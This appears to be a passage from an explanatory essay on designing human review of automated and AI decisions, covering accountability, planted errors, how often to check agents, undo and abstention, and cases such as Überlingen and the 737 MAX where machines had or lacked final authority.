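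People may check more carefully if they will have to explain their decisions. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in 2000 with students doing a flight task like the one in their earlier experiments. Students who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. Accountability for other aspects of the work did not have this effect, so targets need to be chosen carefully. For example, a reviewer who is accountable for the number of files closed each day has a reason to check less.

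The evidence on accountability is mixed. Making airline pilots accountable had no significant effect in Mosier and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because pilots already feel responsible for their aircraft.

Accountability can also lead to disuse if reviewers answer for only one kind of mistake. An official who is blamed for every machine error they miss, but never for overturning a correct decision, is safest rejecting anything doubtful. To encourage reviewers to tell correct outputs from wrong ones, an employer has to examine both kinds of mistake and give reviewers enough time to avoid them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* adds that the reviewer should not be someone who benefits when the output is approved.

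### Planted errors

Airport security staff search X-ray images of bags, almost all of which are harmless. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tested how the rarity of targets affects detection, using artificial search tasks that resembled baggage screening. People missed about 7 per cent of targets when half of the pictures contained one, and about 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. Many airports use software that inserts images of guns and bombs into pictures of real bags, then notifies the screener that the threat was fictional. These planted threats make targets less rare and give screeners feedback that the job otherwise lacks.

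Later experiments by Wolfe's group suggest that rarity mainly makes people less ready to report a target, rather than less able to see one. When targets are rare, people miss more of them but also raise fewer false alarms. Planting threats should therefore lead to more catches and more needless searches, but may do little to improve screeners' ability to tell threats from harmless items. An airport can accept the extra searches because opening a harmless bag takes a few minutes, while missing a bomb could kill hundreds of people.

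In the benefits office, the new machine made 50 errors in 10,000 claims, and the trusting reviewer caught 10 of them. Adding about 150 files with planted errors would make errors roughly as common as they were with the old machine. If this raised the reviewer's catch rate from 20 per cent back to 90, the reviewer would read 150 extra files and find 45 of the 50 real errors. Planting errors would help much less if the catch rate had fallen because the remaining errors were subtle.

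Planted errors are useful even if they change nobody's behaviour, because they measure what share of errors reviewers catch. A reviewer who finds 60 of 100 planted errors probably catches between 50 and 70 per cent of similar real ones. The planted errors have to be as hard to spot as the machine's own, or the measured rate will be too high. Somebody also has to make sure that any planted errors the reviewer misses never take effect.

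*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests that a person who misses a planted error could be given a break, a different task or retraining. It also acknowledges that testing people this way is workplace surveillance, that managers may use the results to judge employees, and that people may learn to do well on the test instead of doing the job well.

### Asking less often

The people who supervise AI agents often have too many requests to consider properly. Asking them only at the end doesn't solve this. According to *When Should Users Check?* (2025), users then had to search the agent's history from the beginning for the mistake, correct it and have the agent redo the work. Checking every step cancelled the benefit of having an agent, and one participant would rather have done the task alone.

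The best interval between reviews depends on how often the agent makes mistakes. An agent that gets 98 per cent of its steps right will make at least one mistake in about a third of 20-step tasks. Checking after every five steps saves time and effort because it takes four reviews instead of twenty, and each mistake means redoing at most about five steps. It helps people tell correct steps from mistakes only if they look harder in each of four reviews than they did in each of twenty, which is plausible but needs testing.

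Designers can also let the machine act and let the person undo the action. *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (You and Zhou, 2026) compared three versions of a system that recognises medicines and records when people take them. Of the 32 participants who tried all three, 17 preferred automatic recording with an undo button, 12 preferred confirming each record first, and 3 preferred full automation. Undo also scored highest on average for trust and reliance, but not clearly higher than confirmation. Some older people liked full automation because poor memory, weak eyesight or shaking hands made every extra step a burden.

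The study measured opinions and didn't test whether people noticed mistakes, so it can't show which version is safer. Undo works only if someone notices the error in time and the action is reversible. A person can correct a record of a pill they never took, but can't reverse having swallowed the wrong one. For this reason, You and Zhou recommend explicit confirmation for rare actions with serious consequences.

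A system can also withhold advice when it is likely to be wrong. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested how people respond to an AI that advises on only some of their financial decisions. People who considered themselves expert accepted more of the advice they received, while others tended to accept less. The researchers made all the advice sound and withheld it at random, so the study mainly shows that abstention can reduce disuse among self-rated experts, not that it helps people spot bad advice.

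When a system withholds advice that is likely to be wrong, people have less bad advice to spot. In the fog example, a camera system that gave no names in fog would leave those 200 vessels to the lookout. Together they would get 870 out of 1,000 right, the best possible result in that example, even if the lookout knew nothing about how fog affects the system. The screen would have to show clearly that the system was withholding a name, so that nobody thought no vessel was there.

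### When the machine should have the last word

Sometimes the person's check makes results worse, and the best remedy is to remove it. For yes-or-no decisions there is a simple condition. Let p be the share of the machine's decisions that are right, b the share of its wrong decisions that the person overturns, and a the share of its right decisions that the person overturns. The check reduces the number of errors only if b(1 − p) is greater than ap, or

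b / a > p / (1 − p)

With a machine that is right 90 per cent of the time, a reviewer corrects more errors than they introduce only if they are more than 9 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one. At 99 per cent, the ratio must be above 99. The trusting reviewer in the benefits office overturned 20 per cent of wrong decisions and 0.2 per cent of right ones, a ratio of 100. That reviewer was very good at telling wrong decisions from right ones, but the new machine was right 99.5 per cent of the time, so the ratio had to be above 199. A remedy that only lowers trust cannot help here. If it doubles both rates, the ratio stays the same and the reviewer does twice as much harm.

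This calculation counts all errors equally. If letting an error through is a hundred times worse than overturning a right decision, the required ratio falls from 199 to about 2, and review is well worthwhile. This is a good reason to keep human reviewers where a missed error would be disastrous and a needless override merely annoying, as long as they have time to judge. The case is weaker for routine approvals, such as most of a coding agent's permission requests, where an automatic check blocked many more dangerous commands than people did.

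In some emergencies people don't have time to judge. Lee and See accept that automation should have final authority over some time-critical decisions. US Air Force F-16s have carried a system with this authority since 2014. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot hasn't reacted, the system pulls it up and then returns control. In 2016 it saved a student pilot who had passed out and could not have approved the maneuver.

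In July 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, in southern Germany. The collision-avoidance system on one of them, a Russian airliner, instructed the crew to climb while an air traffic controller told them to descend. The crew followed the controller. The other aircraft was already descending on its own system's instructions, and the collision killed all 71 people on both aircraft. Because of this accident, international rules now require pilots to follow the system even if a controller contradicts it.

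A machine that can act faster than people can correct it can cause a disaster. On the Boeing 737 MAX, software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The pilots could switch the system off, but they first had to work out what was happening, and before the first crash Boeing had left the software out of their manuals. Designers need to test what such a machine does when a sensor fails, not only how well it performs when everything works.
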